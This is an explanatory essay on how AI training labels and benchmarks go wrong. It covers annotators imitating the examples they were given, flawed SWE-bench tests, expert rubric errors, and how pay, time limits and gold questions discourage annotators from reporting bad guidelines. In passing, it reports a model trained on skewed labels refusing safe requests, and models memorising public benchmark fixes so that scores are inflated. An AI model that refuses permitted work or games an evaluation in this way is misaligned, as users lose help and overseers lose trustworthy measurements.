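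On average, 72.7% of the examples shared one pattern, which then appeared in 60.5% of the workers' questions. In MC-TACO, a benchmark that tests common sense about time, all three examples about the duration of events used "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions about duration. In some benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. About 36% of the examples for Quoref asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the finished questions.

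Some patterns may come from the task itself, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore compared questions by workers who had seen examples with questions by workers who hadn't, for MC-TACO and Quoref. The dominant pattern was much less common without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least part of it.

The narrow wording matters because a benchmark is supposed to measure a general skill. The researchers trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and questions that didn't. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was widest on DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning whose examples mostly asked how many yards, points or field goals there were. The score there was 75.7 on questions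 with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. When the model trained on all the questions, it did slightly better on those outside the pattern than on those within it, so they were not inherently harder.

With full training, the average gap shrank to four points for the smaller models and about one and a half for the larger ones. These models dated from around 2020 and were far weaker than today's, so the study can't show how much such patterns distort current scores. Its finding that people imitate the examples they are given may still apply. Contractors who now write prompts and rubrics for AI companies may do the same with a requester's samples, though Parmar and colleagues did not study that kind of work.

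Each question in these benchmarks was fine on its own. A worker could have noticed that all the examples looked alike, but might reasonably have assumed that the requester wanted more questions like them. Only someone with the whole dataset could see whether other workers were writing the same kind of question.

### Screening SWE-bench

The coding benchmark SWE-bench uses instructions and scoring rules written by people who never meant them to test a model. The instructions are problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the scoring rules are the tests that accompanied each fix. A model receives the report and the project's code but cannot see the tests, and it succeeds if its own fix passes them.

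One task was based on a report that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a later discussion, so a model could repair the function sensibly and still fail.

OpenAI suspected that such tasks were making models look weaker than they were. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how it worked with 93 Python developers to check 1,699 tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the report was and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could also flag any other serious problem in a free-text box.

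The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified reports and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct work. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total and made 500 of the rest into a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been removed.

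Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that annotators can find specification errors systematically. These annotators were skilled and trained for this particular job, and the requester asked them to judge the instructions and scoring rules directly. A single objection was also enough to remove a task, whereas a majority vote would have overruled it.

That rule catches more flawed tasks but also removes more sound ones. Suppose each developer wrongly flags 20% of sound tasks and overlooks 30% of flawed ones. If their mistakes are independent, three developers will together remove 49% of the sound tasks and miss only 2.7% of the flawed ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably overzealous, and accepted the loss of sound tasks so that it could trust those that remained. The 68.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of tasks that were broken.

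Many flawed tasks got through anyway. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Because they reviewed only these tasks, 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark was flawed, although developers had already screened it.

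In just over a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the report, so a working fix with a differently named function would crash the test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't describe. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

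Both kinds of flaw are easier to find after somebody has tried the task. A reviewer can overlook an unfamiliar function name, but it is hard to miss after several good solutions have failed because of it. In 2024, GPT-4o failed most tasks, so a failure was little evidence of a problem with the tests. By 2026, models solved around 80% of the benchmark, so the tasks they still failed were a good place to look for mistakes.

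A model's success on a task could also hide a flaw in the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The benchmark's solutions were public, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. A model that has memorised a fix can meet a requirement that the report never mentions. No developer could tell from the report and the tests that a model had memorised the fix.

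OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken.

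The engineers were particularly likely to object to tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault they chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An audit that starts from failed attempts, like that of SWE-bench Verified, is poorly suited to finding such tests, because they let a model pass when it should fail. However, the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so we don't know what they would have found in the other 445.

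### What annotators can see from where they sit

An annotator can spot a flaw when the item itself contains the evidence for it. The SWE-bench developers could read a report beside its tests and see that the two didn't match. In the other cases, harmless-looking instructions led to a faulty model or benchmark largely because of factors outside any single item.

| Case | What the annotator could see | What was out of view | Who reported the flaw |
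|---|---|---|---|
| Copying summariser | Summaries that repeated the source | How strongly training would amplify a preference for them | Researchers studying the trained model |
| Refused safe requests | Whether their own four answers included a refusal | The balance of good and bad refusals across the data | Researchers, after training |
| Imitated examples | Sample questions that looked alike | What other workers were writing | Outside researchers searching the data |
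| SWE-bench | Reports and tests that didn't match | Which fixes later models would try, and which they would remember | Developers asked to check, then engineers auditing tasks that o3 often failed |

The summarisation labellers were unusually well placed to see how their choices affected the model, because the researchers kept collecting labels while GPT-2 trained and showed them summaries from its latest version. They could have noticed copying become more common. In another part of the project, a programming error reversed the reward, and any labeller would have recognised the fault in the resulting outputs. When a project collects all its labels before training, annotators see only the old model's outputs and never learn how their choices changed it.

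Most annotators also don't know the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to increase. Spotting the problem in the refusal case required knowing that a reward model learns from contrasts between good and bad answers, and then counting refusals across thousands of prompts. An annotator who had been told how reward models learn could have given a useful warning about her own share of the data, but only the requester could count refusals across all of it.

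Knowing the objective would not have been enough for annotators to predict the imbalance. OpenAI's researchers designed the training and had access to all the labels, yet they discovered it only after the model had started refusing everything. It would be unreasonable to expect annotators to predict effects that the designers missed, but they can report when a rule gives a bad result on the item in front of them, and the requester can then work out how far the problem extends.

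These cases can't show how often annotators notice such flaws, because the accounts were written by researchers and describe mistakes that lasted long enough to damage a model or a benchmark. If an annotator had complained about copied summaries in the first week and the team had changed the instructions, the researchers would have had no copying model to write about. An annotator may also have noticed the copying and had nowhere to report it.

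### When experts write the criteria

Expertise in a subject does not guarantee a sound rubric. A chemist should get fewer facts wrong than an AI researcher would, because she knows what a correct synthesis looks like, but her rubric can still ask for the wrong thing.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that NVIDIA built with 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task took one professional 10 to 20 hours. The professional wrote a difficult request, such as one for an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raises money, and then 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer. A reviewer with experience in the same field had to approve the work at each stage. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point.

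The 41.4% figure combines serious mistakes with requests for better wording, so it doesn't mean that experts got that share of the criteria wrong. Wang and colleagues present it as a sign of their high standards. In one physics task, the reviewer accepted the overall logic of the rubric but objected that several criteria relied on variables defined in earlier ones. The language model that graded the answers received one criterion at a time, without the original request, so even a physicist who knew the subject perfectly could write a criterion that it couldn't use.

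The review is also evidence that annotators can spot such faults, since other experts found them. But those experts had time set aside for checking, a list of requirements to check against and the authority to send work back. A lone annotator who receives a finished rubric has none of these.

Even this process let through at least one questionable criterion. It gave credit for identifying the formation of an ylide, a reactive compound used to build larger molecules, as a substitution reaction. In the AI answer, a substitution reaction first produced a phosphonium salt, and a strong base then removed a proton from the salt to produce the ylide. The human expert marked the criterion as met. The grading model marked it as not met, on the grounds that removing a proton formed the ylide.

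Wang and colleagues count this as the grading model's mistake, because they regard the substitution as producing both the salt and the ylide. But the grading model's judgement matches the standard textbook account. The expert may have meant the whole route to the ylide, but the criterion did not specify that, and an answer that described the chemistry precisely could lose credit for doing so.

As with the cover letter, measuring agreement would not necessarily reveal such a fault. Two more experts in the same field repeated 1,127 of the judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.912, but nobody had asked them whether the criteria were right.

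## When pay and scoring reward the wrong label

An annotator who recognises a bad guideline still has to choose a label, and rules about pay, speed or scoring can make it in her interest to choose the worse one. Most of these rules began as protection against careless or dishonest work, which is a real problem for requesters.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as hidden effort. A company can see a label but not how carefully the annotator chose it. When two people prefer different chatbot answers, both may have read closely, or one may have clicked at random. The company can't judge annotators by the finished model either, because the model's training data come from many sources.

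Some annotators click at random. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) included 20 questions with very obvious answers in every session and excluded participants who got more than 20% of them wrong, which removed 7 of 60 sessions.

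However, estimates of carelessness depend on how many failed checks the requester tolerates. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) acknowledges that its attention checks may have been too sensitive. If the study had rejected only people who failed more than one check, the share of inattentive participants would have dropped to 4.61% (26 of 564).

### Paying by the item

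A flat rate per item is easy to budget for and is the default on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) explains that requesters have been slow to pay for time because workers could exaggerate their hours. But a flat rate depends on an estimate of how long the work takes. The paper cites one project that paid 168% more than the actual working times justified, and another that paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage.

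Even an accurate estimate of the average time per task is wrong for many individual items. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, an advertisement for rating work, estimates earnings of $14 an hour but bases pay on the number of tasks completed. At that rate, a task that should take three minutes would pay 70 cents. An annotator who spent six minutes checking a doubtful claim in a chatbot's answer would earn $7 an hour, while one who accepted it after 90 seconds would earn $28. The annotator knows which claims need checking, but the requester sees only that one task took longer, which could mean that the item was difficult or that the annotator took a break.

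An accuracy bonus is one way to pay for the extra care. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to judge whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Some could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. They spent 27% longer on each image than people without the offer (3.14 seconds compared with 2.47). At a flat rate, working that much more slowly would reduce hourly earnings by about 21%.

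The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%. Clear instructions had a much larger effect. Annotators with detailed rules averaged 85.6%, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The bonus made a significant difference only for the group with detailed rules, which suggests that extra effort helps little when annotators lack the information they need.

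Part of the advantage of detailed rules comes from how the researchers defined a correct answer. One researcher had labelled the images using the detailed rules, which required ramps to have a handrail. An annotator with the short instruction could reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. The bonus therefore favoured people who had received the detailed rules. Someone with 85.6% accuracy would have about an 84% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 52% for someone with 74.9% accuracy.

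### Time limits and hidden overtime

Vendors set time targets to control costs and to stop workers from charging for idle hours. Much of the evidence about how such targets affect commercial AI work comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks.

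People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, and the publishers campaign for better conditions. The report also contains slips, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". It is good evidence that certain practices exist, but its percentages don't describe American data workers in general.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of this group thought the times were often too short to work accurately. Over 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week. A worker for the vendor Telus said he had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If he took ten minutes, he said, he would get paid for five. If he passed the video after watching only part of it, his label would look the same as one from somebody who had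 watched it all.

Annotators can also hide that a time limit is too short. According to 凤凰网, a television writer on Mercor projects had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that a task had run over. He began switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he exceeded the limit. Another project cut a retail expert's time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If a task takes five hours but everyone records three and a half, the manager has good reason to think the limit is realistic, and perhaps to lower it again. Mercor says it needs the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

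凤凰网's article is a Chinese version of an investigation by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine. A passage from the original, quoted in the blog post *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026), describes workers asking on Slack how long a batch of tasks would last, to find out whether they could sleep. When nobody told them, they exchanged tips on staying awake. The requester would receive their labels without knowing how tired they were.

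Lim and colleagues tested the effect of limited viewing time. Thirty people each identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, but people could then take as long as they liked to answer.

| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
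| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

The averages count two similar terriers as one breed. Each group had only ten people, so the slight drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance, though Lim and colleagues suggest boredom as the cause.

Combining several people's answers corrected most of the mistakes. When the researchers sampled three people from the 0.1-second group and kept only the labels with a strong consensus, 99.6% were correct. But only about 161 of the 250 images reached that consensus. A requester who discarded the rest, instead of having them relabelled with more time, would have an accurate dataset that lacked many of the difficult images.

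The annotators had a fairly good idea of which pictures those were. In a survey afterwards, they named small dogs, puppies and pictures with several dogs as difficult, and accuracy in the 0.1-second group was lower on all three. They also named dark-coloured dogs, but the group got 88.6% of those right, no worse than its overall average. Their comments helped show where the labels were weak, but the requester still needed to check them against the data.

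*Counting on Consensus* cites this experiment to support the claim that strict viewing limits reduce satisfaction. Lim and colleagues concluded the opposite, that people preferred shorter limits, but they relied on a questionnaire about how participants felt in general. Six of the ten people in the fastest group complained that the time was too short. The researchers paid all participants and warn against tasks that expire without payment.

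Commercial time pressure may also bias annotators' mistakes in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that hurried annotators fall back on superficial features of an answer, and recommends that requesters review unusually fast work. That review would catch one person rushing, but it would miss the problem if the time limit makes everyone rush, because nobody's speed would be unusual.

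In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of working conditions that push annotators' preferences in the same direction. If 20% of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, overall preference for that kind rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15). As with a faulty rule, collecting more labels does not reduce this shift. If opinion was evenly split before, a reward model that fitted the new labels exactly would score that kind of answer about 0.12 higher. With the penalty of 0.1 that OpenAI used for its news summariser, training would multiply the odds of such answers by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

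The calculation shows that a shared shift would survive averaging, but not that one exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure annotators, and the 20% and 15 points are illustrative. They hypothesise that distressed annotators favour answers offering immediate emotional validation, and that models learn this style from them. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers.

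### Gold questions with wrong answers

Two guides from Appen, a large vendor, describe uses of gold questions that assume the answer key is right. *Quality Management* presents gold questions as a way to train annotators as well as to remove poor ones. *Guide To Test Question Settings* states that an annotator who falls below the requester's minimum accuracy at any time loses access to the job, and that the system disregards all of that person's answers.

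If a requester suspends annotators who score below 85% on gold questions, and 20% of the preset answers are wrong, an annotator who answers every question correctly will score 80% and be suspended. Annotators can avoid suspension by guessing the preset answer to each question and giving it even when it is wrong.

Smaller errors in the key can also get good annotators removed. The table assumes two possible labels and an annotator whose occasional mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key.

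| Preset answers that are wrong | Score if the annotator is always right | Score if the annotator is right 90% of the time | Score if the annotator always matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 100% |

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, an annotator who is right 90% of the time falls below the 85% threshold, although she would have passed with a correct key. Luck also matters, especially early on. If 20% of the key is wrong, an annotator who is always right has a 41% chance of scoring at least 85% on 20 randomly drawn gold questions but only a 13% chance on 100, so she is more likely to be suspended the longer she works.

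Annotators can learn the answer key from gold questions, which Appen recommends partly because they give continuous feedback. If the key's wrong answers come from a mistaken rule, such as treating mild complaints as neutral, the feedback teaches annotators that rule, and they may then apply it to ordinary items. Isolated typing errors have no pattern to learn, but annotators may still remember the questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers can recognise and flag gold questions when a small set keeps reappearing.

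Appen's *How to* guide to monitoring these questions gives two examples of faulty keys. In one, the key classified a tweet as neutral, but every annotator called it negative, and Appen agrees with them. In the other, every annotator reported that a tweet had 11 likes, but the key gave a different number. The guide suggests that the count had probably risen since the requester wrote the question.

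Appen lets annotators contest a gold question and automatically pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its questions. These safeguards work best when nearly everyone spots the mistake. If the answer key for a medical job contained an outdated dosage, and only two of the 50 annotators, both pharmacists, noticed, the question would have a miss rate of 4% and the pharmacists would appear to be wrong. Annotators who give the expected answer to protect their scores make a faulty question even harder to find.

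Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions that look like ordinary items and have very certain answers. They tested this with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. Annotators who answered all the realistic gold questions correctly did better on the other items than those who didn't, and this gap was larger than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The experiment shows that realistic gold questions are better at identifying accurate annotators, but it doesn't show that they make anyone more accurate.

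Their mathematical model also suggests that adding gold questions reduces the uncertainty about who passes only slowly. An annotator who knows that the test is long and that she is comfortably above the pass mark can put in less effort and still be fairly sure of her bonus. In the model, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, it would shrink exponentially.

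To find gold questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to pick the pairs of answers whose ranking it predicts most confidently. In most of the six datasets they examined, its predictions matched the human choice for over 90% of the most confidently ranked tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then check the selection, which is important because a reward model can be confidently wrong. If one had learned to favour copied summaries, it could supply gold questions that penalise annotators who prefer original ones.

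### Scoring against the majority

Scoring annotators by their agreement with each other requires no answer key, and it exposes people who click at random because their labels rarely match anyone else's. But it also rewards an annotator for predicting her colleagues' answers. Suppose she recognises a tweet as sarcastic but thinks that each of three colleagues has a 70% chance of reading it as praise. If her score depends on matching their majority, she can expect the label "positive" to earn the point 78% of the time. The requester would see better agreement but couldn't tell that she had changed her answer.

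In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on its engineering blog, the medical AI company Qure.ai explains that it uses hidden answer keys because agreement can't expose mistakes that annotators share. This makes sense for transcription if someone has checked the key, because a recording usually has a correct transcript.

On subjective tasks, filters can misclassify honest annotators with minority views as spammers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared three ways of identifying spammers from their labels, including simple agreement. Many methods were about equally accurate, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the range of opinions without identifying spammers more accurately. A requester who wants to measure how opinions differ should therefore remove very few people as suspected spammers based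 on their labels.

### Unpaid rejections and suspensions

Refusing to pay for bad work deters people from submitting nonsense, but it also makes unusual labels risky to submit, even when they are correct. For this reason, Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviewees mostly put the requester's instructions above their own views. A worker who doesn't know why a task failed can only guess what the requester wants.

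In the *Ghost Workers* survey, only 14% of respondents said that the standards they had to meet were completely clear. Of the 31% who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform withholds its reasons to avoid helping scammers. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents honest workers from pointing out that a check was wrong.

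A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said workers had to reach 97% accuracy, based on documents that did not cover the range of AI answers they had to rate. If a vendor measured that accuracy with gold questions, a worker who was always right would fail once more than 3% of the answers in the key were wrong. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down his work. Managers often advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing, but this leaves the reviewer's mistake uncorrected.

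Requesters can discard data and still pay for it. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, removed the work of 26 people. The team judged that ten had made obvious bad-faith efforts and that the other 16 had tried to follow the instructions but failed despite repeated feedback. It paid everyone it believed had worked in good faith. The team carefully read each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations, which took time but let it distinguish confusion from cheating.

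### Paying when the model fails

AI companies want examples of tasks their models can't yet do, because a model learns little from those it can already do. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor asks workers for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project with a two-hour limit that paid workers nothing if they couldn't make the model fail.

A worker close to the deadline has a reason to write a confusing request, add an unreasonable criterion to the rubric or count a good answer as a failure. She knows whether she has found a real weakness in the model, but the requester sees only the request, the preset answer and a model response marked as wrong.

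Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share that contain honest mistakes. Suppose workers write 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong preset answer. The model correctly answers 80% of the 950 sound questions and fails the other 190. It also appears to fail all 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. The requester keeps these 240 questions, of which 21% are faulty, although the workers made mistakes in only 5% of the questions they wrote. Checking the answers becomes more important as models improve, because if a model solves 95% of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept will be faulty.

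The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, tested questions on leading models and then had experts review them. Scale AI, one of the organisers, reports that 13,000 questions went to reviewers and 3,000 were in the public release. Review on this scale is expensive, and reviewers must be able to tell a hard question from one with a wrong answer.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

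Hard tasks and short time limits tempt annotators to use chatbots. According to 凤凰网, the retail expert whose time limit fell to three and a half hours switched off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

Vendors forbid annotators from using AI because they sell human judgement, and because models trained on AI-generated text can deteriorate. In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three contractors on these projects, two of them working through Mercor. Two said that others had been dismissed. One, who admitted using AI for "a little boost", shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the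 "authenticity" of their work. According to one internal document, a project could have more than 10,000 contractors, but it's unclear from Cox's account how many used AI or were dismissed.

Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgement, and that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it was unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It told them to look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work, but not to explain their suspicions, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

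These precautions are reasonable, but speed is an ambiguous clue when contractors are under pressure to finish quickly. Someone who pauses the timer to read the instructions, as the television writer did, could look suspiciously fast even if he did all the work himself. To explain his speed, he would have to admit breaking the time-recording rules.

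## Why annotators' knowledge seldom reaches researchers

An annotator who realises that a rule produces bad labels can follow it, quietly ignore it or report it. Only a report gives the requester a chance to fix the rule. But on large projects, annotators rarely deal directly with the requester, and the people between them have their own interests.

### From the annotator to the client

*Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a study of annotation centres in China. One researcher worked in a centre for nine weeks as an intern, and the team interviewed 16 annotators. A client passes its data to an intermediary, which hands the tasks to a service provider. Reviewers there check the annotators' labels, and quality inspectors check them again. The client's own inspectors then test the work they receive. Work that fails a check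 usually goes back for correction.

These checks are meant to find labels that depart from the client's requirements. Clients typically demand over 95% accuracy, and a worker who had been both an annotator and a reviewer told the researchers that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements". So a reviewer who approves a label because it matches a faulty rule has done her job properly. Zhang and colleagues describe labels moving up the chain and corrections coming down, but no step for sending a doubtful rule back to the client.

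Suppose an annotator reports such a rule anyway. Her team lead must pass the report to the vendor's quality staff, who must pass it to the account manager, who must raise it with the requester, who must act on it. If each of the four does so 56% of the time, the report has only about a 10% chance of changing the guidelines. This can happen without anyone being negligent, since the team lead may think she knows the answer, and the account manager may not want to bother a client about what looks like a rare case.

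In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe this kind of filtering at an annotation company in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. They found that workers' concerns pass through layers of management and "hardly ever reach requesters". On one project, workers had to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents, then alter some of the pictures, so that an online retailer could train software to detect fakes. The workers were uneasy and asked questions. A manager said that managers had to convince them nobody would misuse the documents, but couldn't reveal too much of the client's idea because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

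Alamo also records the changes that clients make to their instructions. Miceli and Posada call these records a form of insurance, because the company can use them to prove that it labelled the data as instructed. The records protect the vendor as long as its labels follow the guidelines, even if the guidelines are wrong. Alamo does send clients a monthly report that includes the problems it encountered, but according to one of its quality analysts, some clients insist on getting the report and never look at it.

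Platforms have fewer managers, but a worker may have nobody to write to. Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they call Workerhub, Tasksource and Clickrating. Workers on all three could neither change the labels on their screens nor suggest new ones. Clickrating invited comments, but mainly on the search results and other outputs that workers were rating. A man whom Workerhub had expelled without explanation said he could have asked why in the platform's Discord channel, but added that "if you ask anything, you get banned". His account shows that workers may stay silent because they believe they would be punished for asking questions, though it doesn't establish that Workerhub did this.

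### Unknown clients, unknown purposes

Annotators often don't know who the client is. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 data-work firms operating in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Industry secrecy had kept these relationships hidden, so the researchers worked with a union of African data workers and a non-governmental organisation to map them.

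Flaws are also harder to recognise when companies keep the purpose of the labels secret. On one Clickrating project, workers decided whether social media posts were "building awareness". A post recommending a restaurant for its food and karaoke counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not. The category excluded political posts. An annotator who saw a post publicising a protest march could not tell whether the exclusion was an oversight or what the company wanted, since that depended on how it planned to use the labels.

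Alamo's workers told Miceli and Posada that they would do better work if they knew more about requesters and their products. This confirms what researchers in the European driving study had heard second-hand. Most workers also said that when they were unsure about an instruction, they would accept the requester's interpretation, because the requester knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. This is a reasonable policy that workers might follow even without fear.

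Requesters also overlook things. The instructions for one street-scene project told workers to use the ordinary "pedestrian" label for anyone sitting on the ground or a bench. A later update added a separate label for people lying down. Miceli and Posada point out that the requester had not at first considered that some people lie or sleep in the street. The instructions record the correction but not who prompted it, so we can't tell from them whether an annotator's report reached the requester.

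### Does dependence make annotators obey?

Miceli and Posada argue that poverty and dependence lead annotators to follow instructions they doubt. Requesters write their own assumptions and commercial aims into the guidelines, and vendors enforce the guidelines through fixed menus of labels, accuracy scores and the threat of dismissal. Workers with few other ways to earn a living cannot risk objecting, so the requester's assumptions end up in the data, including those the workers recognise as mistaken.

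The researchers collected their evidence between 2019 and 2021, analysing 210 instruction documents and interviewing 41 workers, six managers and eight requesters. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, when by their account the country's minimum wage was about $1 a month. One worker, who had diabetes and paid for her own insulin, said the platform was her only source of income. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. Alamo paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, and recruited from slums in and around Buenos Aires. A project manager said the company preferred not to hire applicants who might find work elsewhere.

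The instructions often included threats. In one document, the requester said it valued workers' individual opinions, then warned that it would ban anyone who gave low-quality answers and withhold their pay. Tasksource trained its workers in unpaid, week-long "boot camps", where they learned that success depended on thinking like a machine. Gonzalo, a Workerhub annotator, said that as a Latino he would interpret a phrase such as "kick the latinos out" differently from the requester. He expected the requester not to count it as hateful and to mark him wrong if he disagreed.

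This is good evidence that workers followed rules they doubted and that many feared losing work, but weaker evidence that fear made them obey, because the study didn't compare them with annotators who had savings or another job. The researchers found the platform workers through online groups and personal referrals, so these workers' experiences may not be typical. Alamo's workers, who had regular salaries and spoke well of the company, also deferred to clients. They had organised to win permanent jobs and were negotiating for better healthcare and permission to work from home, so they were evidently willing to press the company over their own conditions. Perhaps they saw less reason to do so over a client's labels.

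Workers in rich countries face this pressure too. CWA, the union involved in the *Ghost Workers* survey, concluded that American data workers face conditions similar to those in the global South. A civil rights attorney who earns $400 an hour and has a practice to return to has much less to lose by objecting to a bad rubric. If dependence on the work is the main obstacle, she should report flaws more often than a worker in Caracas does, but neither study tested this.

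The Venezuelan workers shared what they knew with each other. A Tasksource worker named Yolima said that errors occurred all the time, and that members of Facebook and WhatsApp groups warned each other about tasks with bugs that marked correct answers as wrong. Other workers wrote guides that translated the instructions into Spanish and explained how to avoid a ban. A requester could have learned about some of these faults by reading the groups' messages. Workers who had seen a warning could avoid the faulty task and leave it to people who hadn't.

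### The price of a report

A simple example shows why an annotator might keep quiet even if the risk of punishment is small. The figures are illustrative. Writing a clear report takes ten unpaid minutes, worth $2.50 to an annotator who earns $15 an hour. There is a 1% chance that somebody will consider her difficult and that she will lose $600 of future work, which is an expected cost of $6. There is also a 10% chance that the requester will fix the rule. The fix would save her $20 worth of frustration and rejected tasks, an expected benefit of $2. On average, she loses $6.50 by reporting:

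0.10 × $20 − $2.50 − 0.01 × $600 = −$6.50

If the fix would save the requester $5,000 in relabelling, the same report is worth an expected $500 to them. The annotator bears all the costs of reporting but gets very little of the benefit.

| Arrangement | Expected result for the annotator |
|---|---|
| Unpaid report, 1% risk of losing work, 10% chance of a fix | −$6.50 |
| The requester pays for her time | −$4.00 |
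| Nobody loses work for reporting | −$0.50 |
| The chance of a fix rises to 40% | −$0.50 |
| The requester pays for her time and nobody loses work for reporting | +$2.00 |

No single change in the table is enough to make reporting worthwhile. A promise not to punish anyone removes most of the loss, but the annotator still gives up ten minutes of paid work for a small chance of a benefit. Her estimate of the risk of dismissal matters more than the actual risk. If she thinks it is 5%, her expected loss is $30.50, even if the vendor has never dismissed anyone for complaining.

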